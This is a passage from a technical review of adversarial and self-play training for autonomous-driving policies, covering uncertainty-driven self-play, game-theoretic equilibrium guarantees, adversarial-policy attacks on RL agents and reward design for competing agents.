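Zhang and colleagues then used the finished teacher, without retraining it, to create training data for two driving systems that use laser-scanner readings. The first system reached its goal without a collision or traffic violation in 92.6% of dangerous scenes, compared with 83.1% when trained on adversarial data and 40.2% when trained on ordinary highway data. The second had no collisions, but it reached its goal in only 64.2% of dangerous scenes. On the ordinary highway, it covered about 35% less distance than the same system trained on highway data. Zhang and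 colleagues acknowledge that this system became more conservative, so the solvability term does not always prevent excessive caution.

### Rewarding cars for making their neighbours uncertain

Regret and asymmetric self-play both need a second driver to show that the ego could have done better. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) instead look for situations where the ego's own network produces inconsistent outputs. Their method, UncArms, uses one network to drive every car. In each training episode, half the cars are neutral and get only the ordinary driving reward. The other half are probing cars, which also get a reward for increasing their neighbours' uncertainty. In the tests, every car is neutral.

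The estimate relies on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. For each observation, Marvi and colleagues run the network five times with different parts switched off. Each run gives an estimate V of the reward still to come and a set of probabilities π for the possible actions. The uncertainty is the sum of two measures of how far the runs disagree:

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(V_k-\bar V)^2} \;+\; \left(H\Big[\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\pi_k\Big] - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}H[\pi_k]\right)$$

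The first term is the standard deviation of the value estimates. In the second, H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. Suppose there are only two runs and two actions. If one run gives braking a probability of 1 and the other gives accelerating a probability of 1, each has an entropy of 0, but their average is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69, so the second term is 0.69. If both runs give 50–50, the term is 0 because their predictions agree. The estimate therefore identifies situations where training has not settled what the network should do, rather than those where either action will do.

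A probing car i receives this extra reward at each step:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j} \big(U_j(t) - U_j(t-1)\big)$$

The sum covers the three cars nearest to the probing car. Marvi and colleagues reward the change in uncertainty because rewarding its level would encourage the probing car to find a neighbour that is already uncertain and stay beside it. Suppose a neighbour is stuck at a junction with a constant uncertainty of 0.8. Over 50 steps, it would contribute 40 to a level-based sum and nothing to a change-based one. A neighbour whose uncertainty rises from 0.1 to 0.5 contributes 0.4 to the change-based sum, but this is cancelled if its uncertainty falls back to 0.1.

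The argument is sensible, but Marvi and colleagues did not train a version that rewards the level of uncertainty, so its practical importance is unknown. Rewarding the change in uncertainty also has loopholes. A probing car can earn reward for a rise it did not cause by joining a car that is about to enter a difficult junction. Because the three nearest cars can change at every step, it can also leave before the neighbour's uncertainty falls.

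Marvi and colleagues trained UncArms on Waymo scenes with 32 cars each, in an open-source simulator called PufferDrive. For the first 750 million steps, the cars only learned to drive. The probing reward then grew over 250 million steps and stayed at full strength for the last 500 million. A run took about nine hours on one graphics processor. Four runs of each method gave these averages:

| Test | Score: UncArms | Score: plain self-play | Collisions: UncArms | Collisions: plain self-play |
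|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 99.41% | 99.29% | 2.25% | 1.92% |
| nuPlan | 99.12% | 97.97% | 9.53% | 9.61% |
| Argoverse 2 | 82.39% | 78.03% | 9.84% | 9.66% |

The policy drove all the cars in the Waymo test. In the other two tests, which use datasets it wasn't trained on, it drove one car while the others repeated recorded movements.

### Scores that conflict with the collision rates

Marvi and colleagues define the score as the share of cars that reach the goal without a collision. If 2.25% of the cars on Waymo collided, the score could be at most 97.75%, but it is 99.41%. On nuPlan, the limit would be 90.47%, but the score is 99.12%. The figures for plain self-play are inconsistent in the same way, so the score and the collision rate can't both be calculated from the same cars over the same period. The paper gives no denominators that would explain the difference.

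Marvi and colleagues attribute the extra Waymo collisions to failed attempts to reach the goal, and report that 0.29% of cars both reached their goal and collided. But 99.72% of UncArms cars reached their goals. The remaining 0.28% are too few to account for the nearly 2% that would have to collide without reaching their goals.

The simulator's documentation doesn't resolve this. According to Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide*, a car that reaches its goal returns to its starting point by default, and later collisions don't affect its score. But the simulator removes all the other cars at that point, so the car has nothing left to collide with. In the other two modes, a collision at any time in the episode counts against the score. Another version of the documentation, Emerge Lab's *Simulator Guide*, describes both measures as averages over all the controlled cars. Marvi and colleagues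 don't state which mode they used.

Comparisons within a column are probably still informative, since both methods went through the same tests. On Waymo, they do not clearly favour UncArms. It scores 0.12 points higher, and each method's score has a standard deviation of 0.08 points between runs. Marvi and colleagues report that this lead is significant at the 5% level, but a two-sided test on the rounded figures gives a p-value of about 0.08. The same test gives about 0.04 for the increase in collisions, so the evidence that UncArms collides more on Waymo is at least as strong as the evidence that it scores higher.

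The gains on the other datasets are larger and come mostly from reaching the goal more often. On Argoverse 2, 93.05% of cars trained with UncArms reached the goal, compared with 89.33% for plain self-play, while collision rates hardly differed. UncArms seems to have made the driver better at finishing unfamiliar scenes.

### What the ablations explain

Marvi and colleagues changed one part of UncArms at a time and measured the Waymo score:

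| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard UncArms | 99.41% |
| Plain self-play | 99.29% |
| Plain self-play with dropout | 98.50% |
| UncArms, cars not told their role | 99.18% |
| UncArms, no driving-only phase at the start | 98.84% |
| UncArms, 1 / 5 / 10 neighbours instead of 3 | 98.97% / 99.22% / 98.99% |
| UncArms, 25% / 75% probing cars instead of 50% | 99.40% / 99.04% |

On Waymo, dropout alone lowers the score by 0.79 points, and the probing cars more than make up for it. Most of their benefit therefore offsets the loss from dropout, which is used to measure uncertainty. Marvi and colleagues suggest trying other estimators, such as several separate networks, mainly to reduce computation. An estimator that left the driving network unchanged might also keep more of the gain.

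The role signal matters because one network has to drive in two different ways. Each probing car receives a random number up to 0.5 and each neutral car receives 0, and this number scales and shifts the network's internal features. The score fell below that of plain self-play when the signal was removed, and also when cars looked at five neighbours instead of three, so the small advantage on Waymo depends on these settings. It was enough for a quarter of the cars to probe.

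All these ablations use the Waymo score, where UncArms gains least and the collision figures conflict, so they don't show which part of the method produced the larger gains on nuPlan and Argoverse 2.

Uncertainty also predicts failure well, which supports using it as a guide. Marvi and colleagues sorted 113,000 cars by uncertainty and counted those that crashed, left the road or never arrived. The failure rate was 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth and 1.01% in the least uncertain. However, the least uncertain tenth still contains over 100 failures, and a probing car has little reason to look for situations like those.

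### What each reward can still miss

The table compares the methods on three kinds of situation. The entries follow from the reward formulas, not from experiments.

| Situation | Failure-Scenario Maker | Regret (PAIRED) | Asymmetric self-play | UncArms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crash that nobody could avoid | Pays if the attacker gets away | Pays nothing | Costs the teacher | Pays while the situation is unfamiliar |
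| A crash that only a better driver than those in training could avoid | Pays if the attacker gets away | Pays nothing | Costs the teacher | Pays if the five runs disagree |
| A priority rule that the ego follows confidently but people do not | Pays if the failure costs the attacker little | Pays if the second learner copes better | Pays if the teacher finds it and can avoid the crash | Pays little |

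Regret and asymmetric self-play cannot distinguish the first two situations. They discard a crash that a better driver would have avoided, and return to it only if the second learner or the teacher improves. If both learners have the same weakness, it could go undiscovered throughout training. The Failure-Scenario Maker would keep such a crash, but an engineer would have to separate it by hand from the unavoidable ones.

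UncArms has the opposite weakness. Once copies of a driver have practised a private convention about who goes first, all five runs of the network will agree, so uncertainty will be low even though people don't share the convention. Unlike Gigaflow, UncArms keeps the reward weights fixed. It also doesn't reward obeying traffic rules, and Marvi and colleagues acknowledge that its cars may break right-of-way rules.

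Asymmetric self-play is better suited to finding such a convention, because the realism term keeps the teacher's cars driving much as people did. But its reward counts only collisions as failures, so the teacher gets no reward for finding situations where the student forces other cars to brake hard but nobody is hit. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of failure, such as leaving the road, and note that they can't control which kinds of scenario the teacher finds.

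## What an equilibrium guarantees about robustness, and what it does not

When an adversary stops finding failures, either the ego has become hard to beat or the adversary's search has stalled. Game theory describes the first case exactly for two-player zero-sum games, where an ego that plays its part of a Nash equilibrium is guaranteed a minimum average score against any opponent. Trained driving agents rarely meet the conditions for this guarantee.

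### The minimax theorem and exploitability

Suppose the ego has a finite list of options, its opponent has another, and a matrix A gives the ego's score for each pair. The ego chooses among its options with probabilities p and the opponent with probabilities q, so the ego's average score is pᵀAq. The minimax theorem states that

$$\max_{p}\min_{q}\; p^{\top}Aq \;=\; \min_{q}\max_{p}\; p^{\top}Aq \;=\; v$$

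The two sides differ only in who commits first, and both equal v, the value of the game.

An equilibrium policy p* therefore earns at least v on average against every opponent in the game, including irrational ones and ones that have studied p*. Equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that the ego can play its part of one while the opponent plays its part of another, and the result is still v. So the clash of conventions that makes merging cars crash can't occur in a zero-sum game.

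A variation on the two-lane game shows how the guarantee works. The right lane is now slower, so getting through it scores only 0.5:

| | Adversary blocks left | Adversary blocks right |
|---|---|---|
| Ego goes left | 0 | 1 |
| Ego goes right | 0.5 | 0 |

If the ego goes left with probability p, it averages 0.5(1 − p) against an adversary that blocks the left lane and p against one that blocks the right. The two are equal at p = 1/3, where the ego averages 1/3 whatever the adversary does. No policy can guarantee more, so 1/3 is the value of the game.

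The guarantee applies only to the average score, and the ego still scores 0 on many individual drives. A different policy can also score higher against a particular opponent. For example, if the adversary always blocks the left lane, an ego that always goes right scores 0.5, while the equilibrium policy still averages 1/3.

As a formula, a policy's exploitability is

$$e(\pi_1) = v - \min_{\pi_2} J_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

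In the example with the slower right lane, the equilibrium policy guarantees an average payoff of 1/3. Against its worst opponent, always going left falls short of that by 1/3, and choosing each lane half the time falls short by 1/12 because it averages only 1/4.

A policy can have low exploitability and still be unsafe. If the adversary has an attack that no driver could survive, all policies do equally badly in the worst case, so even a policy that drives badly has an exploitability of 0.

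### Opponents outside the game, and drivers who depart from it

An equilibrium bounds the worst case only over the opponents that the game allows. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) state this explicitly in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, where the opponents are a specified set of disturbances to a robot. In the Stanford lane-change experiment, the adversary could turn the steering by at most 4°, so even a perfect equilibrium of that game would guarantee nothing about a disturbance of 5° or about another car on the road. It would cover an icy surface only if the ice affected the car no more than the permitted disturbances could.

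On a road with other drivers, the game is also general-sum, so an equilibrium guarantees much less. An opponent that departs from equilibrium can lower the ego's score, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. In the hypothetical merge, the car that goes first at equilibrium scores 10 if the other driver yields, but −100 if that driver is distracted and fails to yield.

Randomising doesn't restore the guarantee. In the merge's randomised equilibrium, each car averages 8, the same as its security value, but a car using the same strategy averages only about 6 against a driver who always goes.

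In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) likewise note that even the optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative games such as driving, so they tested their attacks in zero-sum games.

### When the assumed payoffs are wrong

An ego that computes an equilibrium must also assume what the other drivers want. Liu and colleagues ask how wrong those assumptions can be before the solution stops being an equilibrium of the real game. They work with costs, which each driver tries to minimise, and define a robustness margin for a solution a*:

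$$\mu = \frac{1}{2}\,\min_i\,\min_{b_i \ne a_i^*}\Big[\hat J_i(b_i, a_{-i}^*) - \hat J_i(a^*)\Big]$$

Ĵᵢ is the cost that the ego assumes for driver i, and the bracket is the extra cost to that driver of switching alone from aᵢ* to another action bᵢ. If no assumed cost is wrong by more than μ, a* is still a Nash equilibrium under the true costs. The factor of one half is needed because the assumed cost can be both too low for the chosen action and too high for the alternative.

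Liu and colleagues apply this to three cars in one lane of a two-lane highway, where a fast car is catching up with a slower one. Each car chooses a lane for the next four seconds. In one equilibrium the fast car changes lane, and in the other the slow car does. Both equilibria have a margin of 0.5, half the cost of a lane change. To make the game easier to solve, the researchers replaced it with a similar one whose costs differed by at most 0.125. That difference was within the margin, so both remained equilibria. The test shows that the approximation was harmless, but it doesn't measure how far a car might misjudge real drivers.

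The margin is larger when the options differ more, because similar actions tend to have similar costs. Liu and colleagues therefore infer that game theory may be more reliable for predicting whether a driver will yield than whether they will brake at 2 or 3 m/s².

An equilibrium's margin doesn't measure how safe it is. In the merge, the equilibrium in which the first car goes has a margin of only 1 point, because going earns that car 2 points more than yielding. An error of that size would at worst lead the car to yield unnecessarily. The margin doesn't reflect the 110 points the car would lose if the other car failed to yield. It also doesn't indicate which equilibrium the other drivers expect.

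### Training that never reaches an equilibrium

So far the ego has been at an equilibrium of some game. Training may not get it there. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied the alternating method of Pinto and colleagues in the linear-quadratic case, which is simple enough to solve exactly. With one-dimensional quantities, the game is

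$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Cw_t, \qquad \text{cost}_t = Qx_t^2 + R_u u_t^2 - R_w w_t^2$$

The state x could be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, u its steering correction and w a disturbance. The ego minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it, so the game is zero-sum. The last term penalises the adversary for strong disturbances instead of setting a hard limit on them. Each policy is a single number, K for the ego and L for the adversary, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx.

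In the paper's example, A is 2.7, so without control any deviation would multiply by 2.7 at every step. B is −0.45, C is −0.15, Q and R_u are 1, and R_w is 2.0736. The equilibrium is at K = −5.50 and L = 0.88.

Zhang and colleagues first started the ego at K = −4.6. With this K, the deviation shrinks by 37% at each step when there are no disturbances, but the system became unstable when the adversary trained against it. A constant disturbance of 1 holds x at about 0.41, which gives the ego a penalty of 3.64 points per step and the adversary a penalty of only 2.07. Doubling the disturbance quadruples the adversary's net gain, so a larger disturbance is always better for the adversary and it has no best response. At the equilibrium K, the same disturbance gives the ego a penalty of only 1.17 points, which is less than the adversary's own penalty, so the adversary has no reason to use it.

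Starting the ego from a better policy, K = −6.6, did not solve the problem. With that policy the ego can withstand any adversary, and the adversary settled on a best response of L = −2.56. Zhang and colleagues then froze the adversary and trained the ego against it, which again moved the ego towards instability. This time it happened because the frozen adversary pushes in proportion to x and incurs a penalty of about 13.6x² per step for doing so. As x grows, this penalty grows faster than the ego's costs. The ego can therefore reduce its total cost without limit by correcting less and letting x grow, which exploits the frozen adversary but makes the policy useless as a controller.

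Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to start training from an ego that already withstands the worst disturbance, and to retrain the adversary to its best response after every small update of the ego. They prove that this procedure converges to the equilibrium and that every ego policy along the way also withstands the worst disturbance. They also describe a way to strengthen a weak starting policy. After they applied it to the start at −4.6, even updating both players at the same time reached the equilibrium.

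These runaway costs can't occur in quite the same form in the lane-change experiment, where the disturbances have a fixed limit and a drive ends when the car leaves the road. But the linear-quadratic case is easier than driving in one respect, because under standard conditions any point where both players' gradients are zero is a Nash equilibrium. This isn't true in general when the policies are neural networks. Training may stop at a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change to its policy but one of them would gain from a large one. It may also cycle, as in the two-lane game, unless the method averages past policies.

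Several of the earlier methods limit the adversary, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* warns that too strong an adversary can reduce robustness. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on training humanoid robots, describes the opposite problem, in which a zero-sum adversary stops improving and the ego overfits to weak attacks.

An approximate equilibrium would be enough for most purposes. If neither player in a zero-sum game could gain more than ε by changing its policy, the ego's exploitability is at most 2ε. This condition is difficult to establish because it requires searching through every policy the opponent could use.

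### Testing a finished policy with a new adversary

Such a search can still reveal exploitability. For any adversary π̂₂ that somebody manages to train against the finished policy,

$$e(\pi_1) \ge v - J_1(\pi_1, \hat\pi_2)$$

A successful attack therefore proves that the policy is exploitable by at least this amount. If an attack fails, a better adversary might still succeed.

Gleave and colleagues ran this test on simulated robots that play simple sports, which other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. They froze each robot's policy and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. The opponent could observe the robot's behavior but had no access to its network. Gleave and colleagues consider a frozen policy realistic for autonomous vehicles, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop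 changing it.

In one game, a human-shaped runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The blocker from self-play won 47% of games, while the new adversary won 86%. The adversary collapsed into a contorted position on the ground and stayed there, and the runner fell over without being touched. The self-play blocker could have raised its win rate by 39 percentage points by changing its policy, so the original pair was not at a Nash equilibrium.

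Two checks suggest that the sight of the adversary caused the falls. When Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary, although it did worse against the normal blocker. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the falls.

Training the runner against the adversary that beat it cut that adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but a runner trained only against the adversary no longer played well against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents largely avoided this. However, new adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first one had. These adversaries now had to trip the runner physically, which Gleave and colleagues take as a sign that repeated rounds of this defence might help.

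Much stronger agents can have similar weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at superhuman settings. The adversaries won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well, and human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the core weakness. By contrast, *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that victim agents retrained against its own adversaries also became substantially more resilient to attacks from other algorithms.

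It is unclear how vulnerable self-driving agents are to attacks of this kind. Gleave and colleagues found that in simulated sumo wrestling, the attack worked much less well on four-legged robots than on human-shaped ones. The four-legged robots' joints gave the adversary 15 observed numbers to manipulate, compared with 24 for the human-shaped robots. An agent that receives only the position and speed of each neighbouring car may therefore be harder to confuse than one that reads camera images. Ma and colleagues tested their best lane-change policy against a new adversary and found no failures, but that adversary could only nudge the controls of a car on an empty road.

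### Training against several adversaries at once

A single adversary may not be enough, partly because the minimax theorem lets each player randomise over all its options. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that most adversarial training instead looks for one policy per player. Their example is a robot that has to walk east in a strong side wind. If the adversary always sends wind from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. Giving the adversary an ordinary randomised policy doesn't help, because it draws a new gust at each step and the gusts roughly cancel out. The robot needs to practise in wind that blows steadily from the north in some episodes and from the south in others.

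The RAP method trains the ego against several adversaries, each starting from a different randomly initialized network. At the start of each episode it picks one of them at random, and that is the only adversary that learns from the episode. Each adversary's reward is the negative of the ego's. If the ego learns to cancel a north wind too well, another adversary can gain by sending wind from the south.

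Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking robots, with adversaries that added disturbances of up to a quarter of the robot's maximum action. They first swapped adversaries between training runs. Egos trained with one adversary scored well against their own but very badly against those from other runs, although all the adversaries had the same powers. Egos trained with three adversaries did well against all of them. That could have meant simply that the three adversaries were weaker, so a second test changed the friction of parts of the robot's body. The table gives average reward over ten training runs per method:

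| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Three adversaries gave better results than one on every robot, though the difference on the Ant was only 2%. The adversaries probably could not imitate the changes in friction, so no equilibrium of the training game would have guaranteed this gain.

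The last column shows egos trained without an adversary, on robots whose mass and friction varied at random. This simpler method did best on two of the three robots. It did badly on the Half-Cheetah because the ego learned to do well at low friction by sacrificing performance in all other conditions. When Vinitsky and colleagues chose a different friction range, random variation became the most robust method there too. This method therefore depends on somebody choosing the range well, whereas RAP doesn't need a range.

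Adding adversaries improved robustness on the Hopper only up to three, after which robustness roughly declined, perhaps because each adversary got less practice. Vinitsky and colleagues don't know why the method works. The group of adversaries may approximate the randomised policy that the theorem requires, or it may be more likely to include one strong adversary.

### Treating other drivers as adversaries for a few seconds

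None of this shows how to drive in a general-sum game where the other drivers are usually reasonable. A driver that plans for the worst would yield at every merge, while one that plans for an equilibrium risks a collision if the other driver isn't paying attention. Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, propose a compromise in which the ego vehicle plans as though everyone else will be hostile for a short time and then go back to normal.

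They do this by changing the cost that the ego assumes for each other road user i:

$$J_i = \int_0^{T_{\text{adv}}} g_{\text{adv},i}\,dt + \int_{T_{\text{adv}}}^{T} g_{\text{coop},i}\,dt$$

In the first phase, g_adv includes the squared distance between the road users, so the other car lowers its cost by moving closer to the ego. In the second, g_coop penalises the other car for coming too close. Chiu and colleagues call this phase "cooperative", but every road user still minimises its own cost. Only the ego must always keep a minimum distance. The ego looks for a Nash equilibrium of the whole game and follows the start of its own plan.

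When T_adv, the length of the hostile phase, is 0, this is an ordinary equilibrium plan. Chiu and colleagues simulated a car meeting an oncoming car on a two-lane road, using a 15-second plan. At T_adv = 0, the ego hardly left its course because its plan assumed the other car would swerve if necessary. At T_adv = 5 seconds, it planned to move outward slightly, which was enough to delay any possible collision until after the hostile phase, when the other car would no longer be trying to collide. In a second scenario, with a turning car and a pedestrian at a junction, extending the hostile phase from 0 to 1 second changed the ego's plan from swerving left to accelerating and swerving right.

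The ego would replan over a receding horizon, as the racing cars did, and the hostile phase would restart with each new plan. Each plan would rely on other drivers to behave well only after the next T_adv seconds, much as a careful driver leaves room for someone else's brief lapse of attention.

The plan still has no worst-case guarantee, even for those first seconds. The imagined opponent minimises its cost over the full 15 seconds, so it avoids attacks that would leave it too close to the ego later. A distracted or reckless driver may not look that far ahead. The model also assumes that opponents keep within set speed limits, and the solver finds only local equilibria. Other drivers' costs are also assumed, with the same risk of error that Liu and colleagues analyse.

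The designer also has to choose T_adv. Chiu and colleagues suggest the longest value that changes the ordinary plan by an acceptably small amount, so the level of caution depends on how much inconvenience the designer will accept. In their simulations, the method solved each game in under 0.75 seconds on a laptop. The simulations show plans rather than completed drives, and don't measure whether the method prevents crashes. Chiu and colleagues left tests with human drivers for later work.

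## Setting rewards when agents compete

An equilibrium can guarantee the ego a certain reward, but the guarantee is only useful if the reward measures good driving. Choosing reward values is hard even when one car learns alone, and opponents make it harder because they learn to exploit loopholes in the rewards.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

Knox and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight simple checks for errors in reward functions. One of them finds the crash risk at which a reward is indifferent between driving and staying put. Let S be the total reward for a successful trip, I the reward for staying put and C the reward for a crash. If the car crashes with probability p, the two choices are equally good when

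$$(1-p)\,S + p\,C = I, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p^* = \frac{S-I}{S-C}$$

If the reward is 10 for success, 0 for staying put and −100 for a crash, driving and staying put have the same expected reward when the crash probability p* is 10/110, or 1 in 11. A car that crashes on 1 trip in 12 therefore earns more on average than a car that stays put. A designer who would accept only one crash in a million trips needs a penalty of about 10 million.

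Knox and colleagues applied their checks to published reward functions for autonomous driving and found flaws in nearly all. Four years later, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that reward design still got too little attention.

The check measures the crash rate that a reward permits, which can be far from the trained car's actual crash rate. Cornelisse and colleagues gave their self-play cars 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, a reward that permits a crash on every second trip. Yet the policy they trained without human data collided in only 2.7% of scenes with recorded traffic. A car usually gives up little by avoiding a crash, so even a small penalty is enough. The permitted rate matters when a car has to give up a lot to stay safe, for example at a busy junction where the only safe choice is to keep waiting.

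Setting the penalty at 10 million creates a different problem. An untrained car crashes often. If it crashes on half its trips, driving scores about −5 million on average and staying put scores 0, so the car learns to stay parked before it can learn to drive. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) keep their crash penalty small for this reason. The penalty that best describes a designer's preferences about the finished driver can therefore work very badly in training.

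### The crash penalty as the adversary's prize

In a zero-sum game, the adversary gains whatever the ego vehicle loses by crashing. In Ma and colleagues' lane-change game, for example, the ego vehicle loses 5 points for leaving the road and the adversary gains 5.

An adversary facing an ego with the rewards above can either delay it until the trip is worthless, so that the ego loses 10 points, or try to cause a crash and let the ego complete the trip if the attempt fails. With a crash penalty of 100, trying to cause a crash is better if it works more than once in 11 attempts. With a penalty of 10 million, one success in a million is enough. Raising the penalty therefore makes the adversary seek crashes above all else.

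Wei and colleagues objected that zero-sum adversaries can gain from harm that has nothing to do with safety. A very large crash penalty is partly welcome because it makes such harm negligible by comparison.

A crash penalty that works in ordinary traffic can make the ego refuse to drive when it trains against an adversary. Suppose a careful ego crashes once in 10 million trips in ordinary traffic. It should drive whether the penalty is 100 points or 10 million. Now suppose a trained adversary can make it crash once in 1,000 trips, however well it drives. With a penalty of 100, driving still averages 9.89 points. With a penalty of 10 million, driving averages about −9,990, so the ego does better by staying parked, as long as the adversary can't hit it there.

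(Ma and colleagues did observe overcautious egos, but their 5-point penalty was too small for this to be the likely cause.)

Giving the adversary its own reward only partly helps. Wei and colleagues' adversary gets 1 point for a collision regardless of the ego's penalty, so the designer can raise that penalty without changing the adversary's incentives. But the adversary is still rewarded only for collisions, and its separate reward doesn't change how the ego weighs its own rewards and penalties. The designer also has to limit how often attacks succeed by weakening them, making them less frequent, or using a reward such as regret, which gives the adversary no points for an unavoidable crash.

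### Scores against opponents that keep changing

When a car trains alone on a fixed task, a rising score means it is getting better at that task. When its opponents are also learning, the score can understate or overstate its progress. If an adversary improves as fast as the ego, the ego's crash rate stays level while its driving improves. *TerraZero* (2026) counts it as an advantage of self-play that the surrounding traffic becomes more competent along with the learner. But the copies also adapt to one another, so the score may rise without the ego getting any better at dealing with agents it hasn't trained with.

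Rewards are hard to compare when agents compete, because each reward produces a different set of opponents. A crash rate of 2% against one set may be a better result than 1% against the other. Comparing two rewards therefore requires testing the agents trained with each one in the same traffic, outside training.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, built such a test from 1,000 Waymo scenes chosen for the amount of interaction they require. A driver scores 0 in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise it gets up to 100 points for comfort, alignment with the lane and staying near the lane's centre. The researchers ran each driver among several kinds of traffic:

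| Driver tested | Among self-play cars | Among IDM cars | Among recorded cars | Among cautious cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, simple reward | 59.53 | 46.69 | 38.81 | 44.34 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 29.06 | 23.99 | 20.60 | 16.54 |
| IDM | 20.52 | 15.05 | 12.13 | 12.44 |

The self-play driver did best in traffic driven by its own policy, and Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training opponents. These scores are weaker evidence for that than they look, because self-play traffic seems to be easier for all three drivers. Moving from self-play traffic to IDM traffic lowered the self-play driver's score by 22%, PDM's by 17% and IDM's by 27%, and neither PDM nor IDM had training opponents to overfit to.

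The choice of test scenes matters as much as the choice of traffic. In a mixture of aggressive, normal and cautious cars, the self-play driver scored 51.46 on the interactive scenes, compared with 24.55 for PDM. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, PDM was slightly ahead. Distelzweig and colleagues also show that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough for a competitive score on nuPlan's Val14 scenes, which is another reason the nuPlan tests in *DriveZero* may have missed the benefits of self-play.

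A driver can also score well on a fixed test by optimising for that test in particular. Distelzweig and colleagues' own driver, which combines PDM with the self-play policy, had the best score in 15 of 16 combinations of scenes and traffic. When PDM finds no acceptable option, the driver compares the learned policy's suggestions using the benchmark's scoring formula, which may explain part of its lead.

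### Rewards for rank

The ego's reward can also depend on its opponents' results. Suppose a racing car leads by 1 second but is about to lose 2 seconds to a faster rival. Blocking would slow the car by 3 seconds and the rival by 5. A reward for progress would discourage blocking because the car loses 3 seconds, but a reward for finishing position would encourage it because the car finishes first instead of second. Obstructing a rival can be rewarded in this way whenever it delays the rival more than the car itself, as Liniger and Lygeros showed with their bonus for staying ahead.

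More dangerously, a reward based purely on the difference between two cars' scores doesn't penalize a crash that hurts both equally. In the hypothetical merge, each car loses 100 points in a crash, so the difference is zero. Going first gains 2 points relative to a car that yields, and yielding to a car that goes loses 2. A car that maximizes only this difference therefore does better to go whatever the other does, and two such cars crash every time. Competitive rewards need a separate penalty for collisions. Sophy's reward had one, although its designers found racing etiquette hard to express.

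### Weighing another driver's outcome

Social psychologists use a measure called social value orientation, or SVO, for how much a person cares about someone else's outcome compared with their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use it to predict human drivers and to set the behaviour of an automated car. Each driver has an angle φ and maximises

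$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi_1)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi_1)\, r_2$$

where r₁ is the driver's own reward and r₂ is the other driver's.

| Angle | Name | What the driver maximises |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | Altruistic | The other driver's reward |
| 45° | Prosocial | The sum of the two rewards |
| 0° | Egoistic | Its own reward |
| −45° | Competitive | Its lead over the other driver |

The formula covers most of the rewards discussed so far. An angle of −45° gives the pure difference reward, and −90° gives −r₂, the reward of a zero-sum adversary, although Schwarting and colleagues' list stops at −45°.

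Suppose a driver on a main road can slow down to let another car merge. Yielding lowers the driver's reward by 1 point and raises the merging car's by 4. If the driver weights its own reward by cos φ and the other car's by sin φ, it yields when 4 sin φ is greater than cos φ, which happens when φ is above about 14°. A designer can therefore make a car more courteous by adjusting one number, φ, instead of writing a rule for each situation.

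It doesn't settle who goes first, though. In the hypothetical merge, at any angle of at least 0° but less than 90°, a car still does best to go if the other yields and to yield if the other goes, so both of the original equilibria remain. If both drivers have angles above 45°, each would rather the other went first, and they may wait for each other.

### Evidence from 92 merges

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges onto a congested California highway. They first learned a reward function from human driving. For each candidate angle, they calculated how a driver with that angle would move and compared this with what the real driver did. The baseline predicted each car separately, treating the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

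| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game, with the best fixed angle for each driver | 0.821 |
| Game, with an angle estimated continuously | 0.753 |

Treating the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the error by only 5%. Most of the improvement came from letting drivers differ in how much they care about others, which is expressed as an angle. Some of that improvement may come from having an extra number to adjust, because the best fixed angle was chosen separately for each interaction. Merging drivers had more competitive angles than the drivers they merged in front of.

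These results are about prediction. The automated car that used the angles drove only in simulation, where it waited for two egoistic cars to pass and then turned left in front of an altruistic one.

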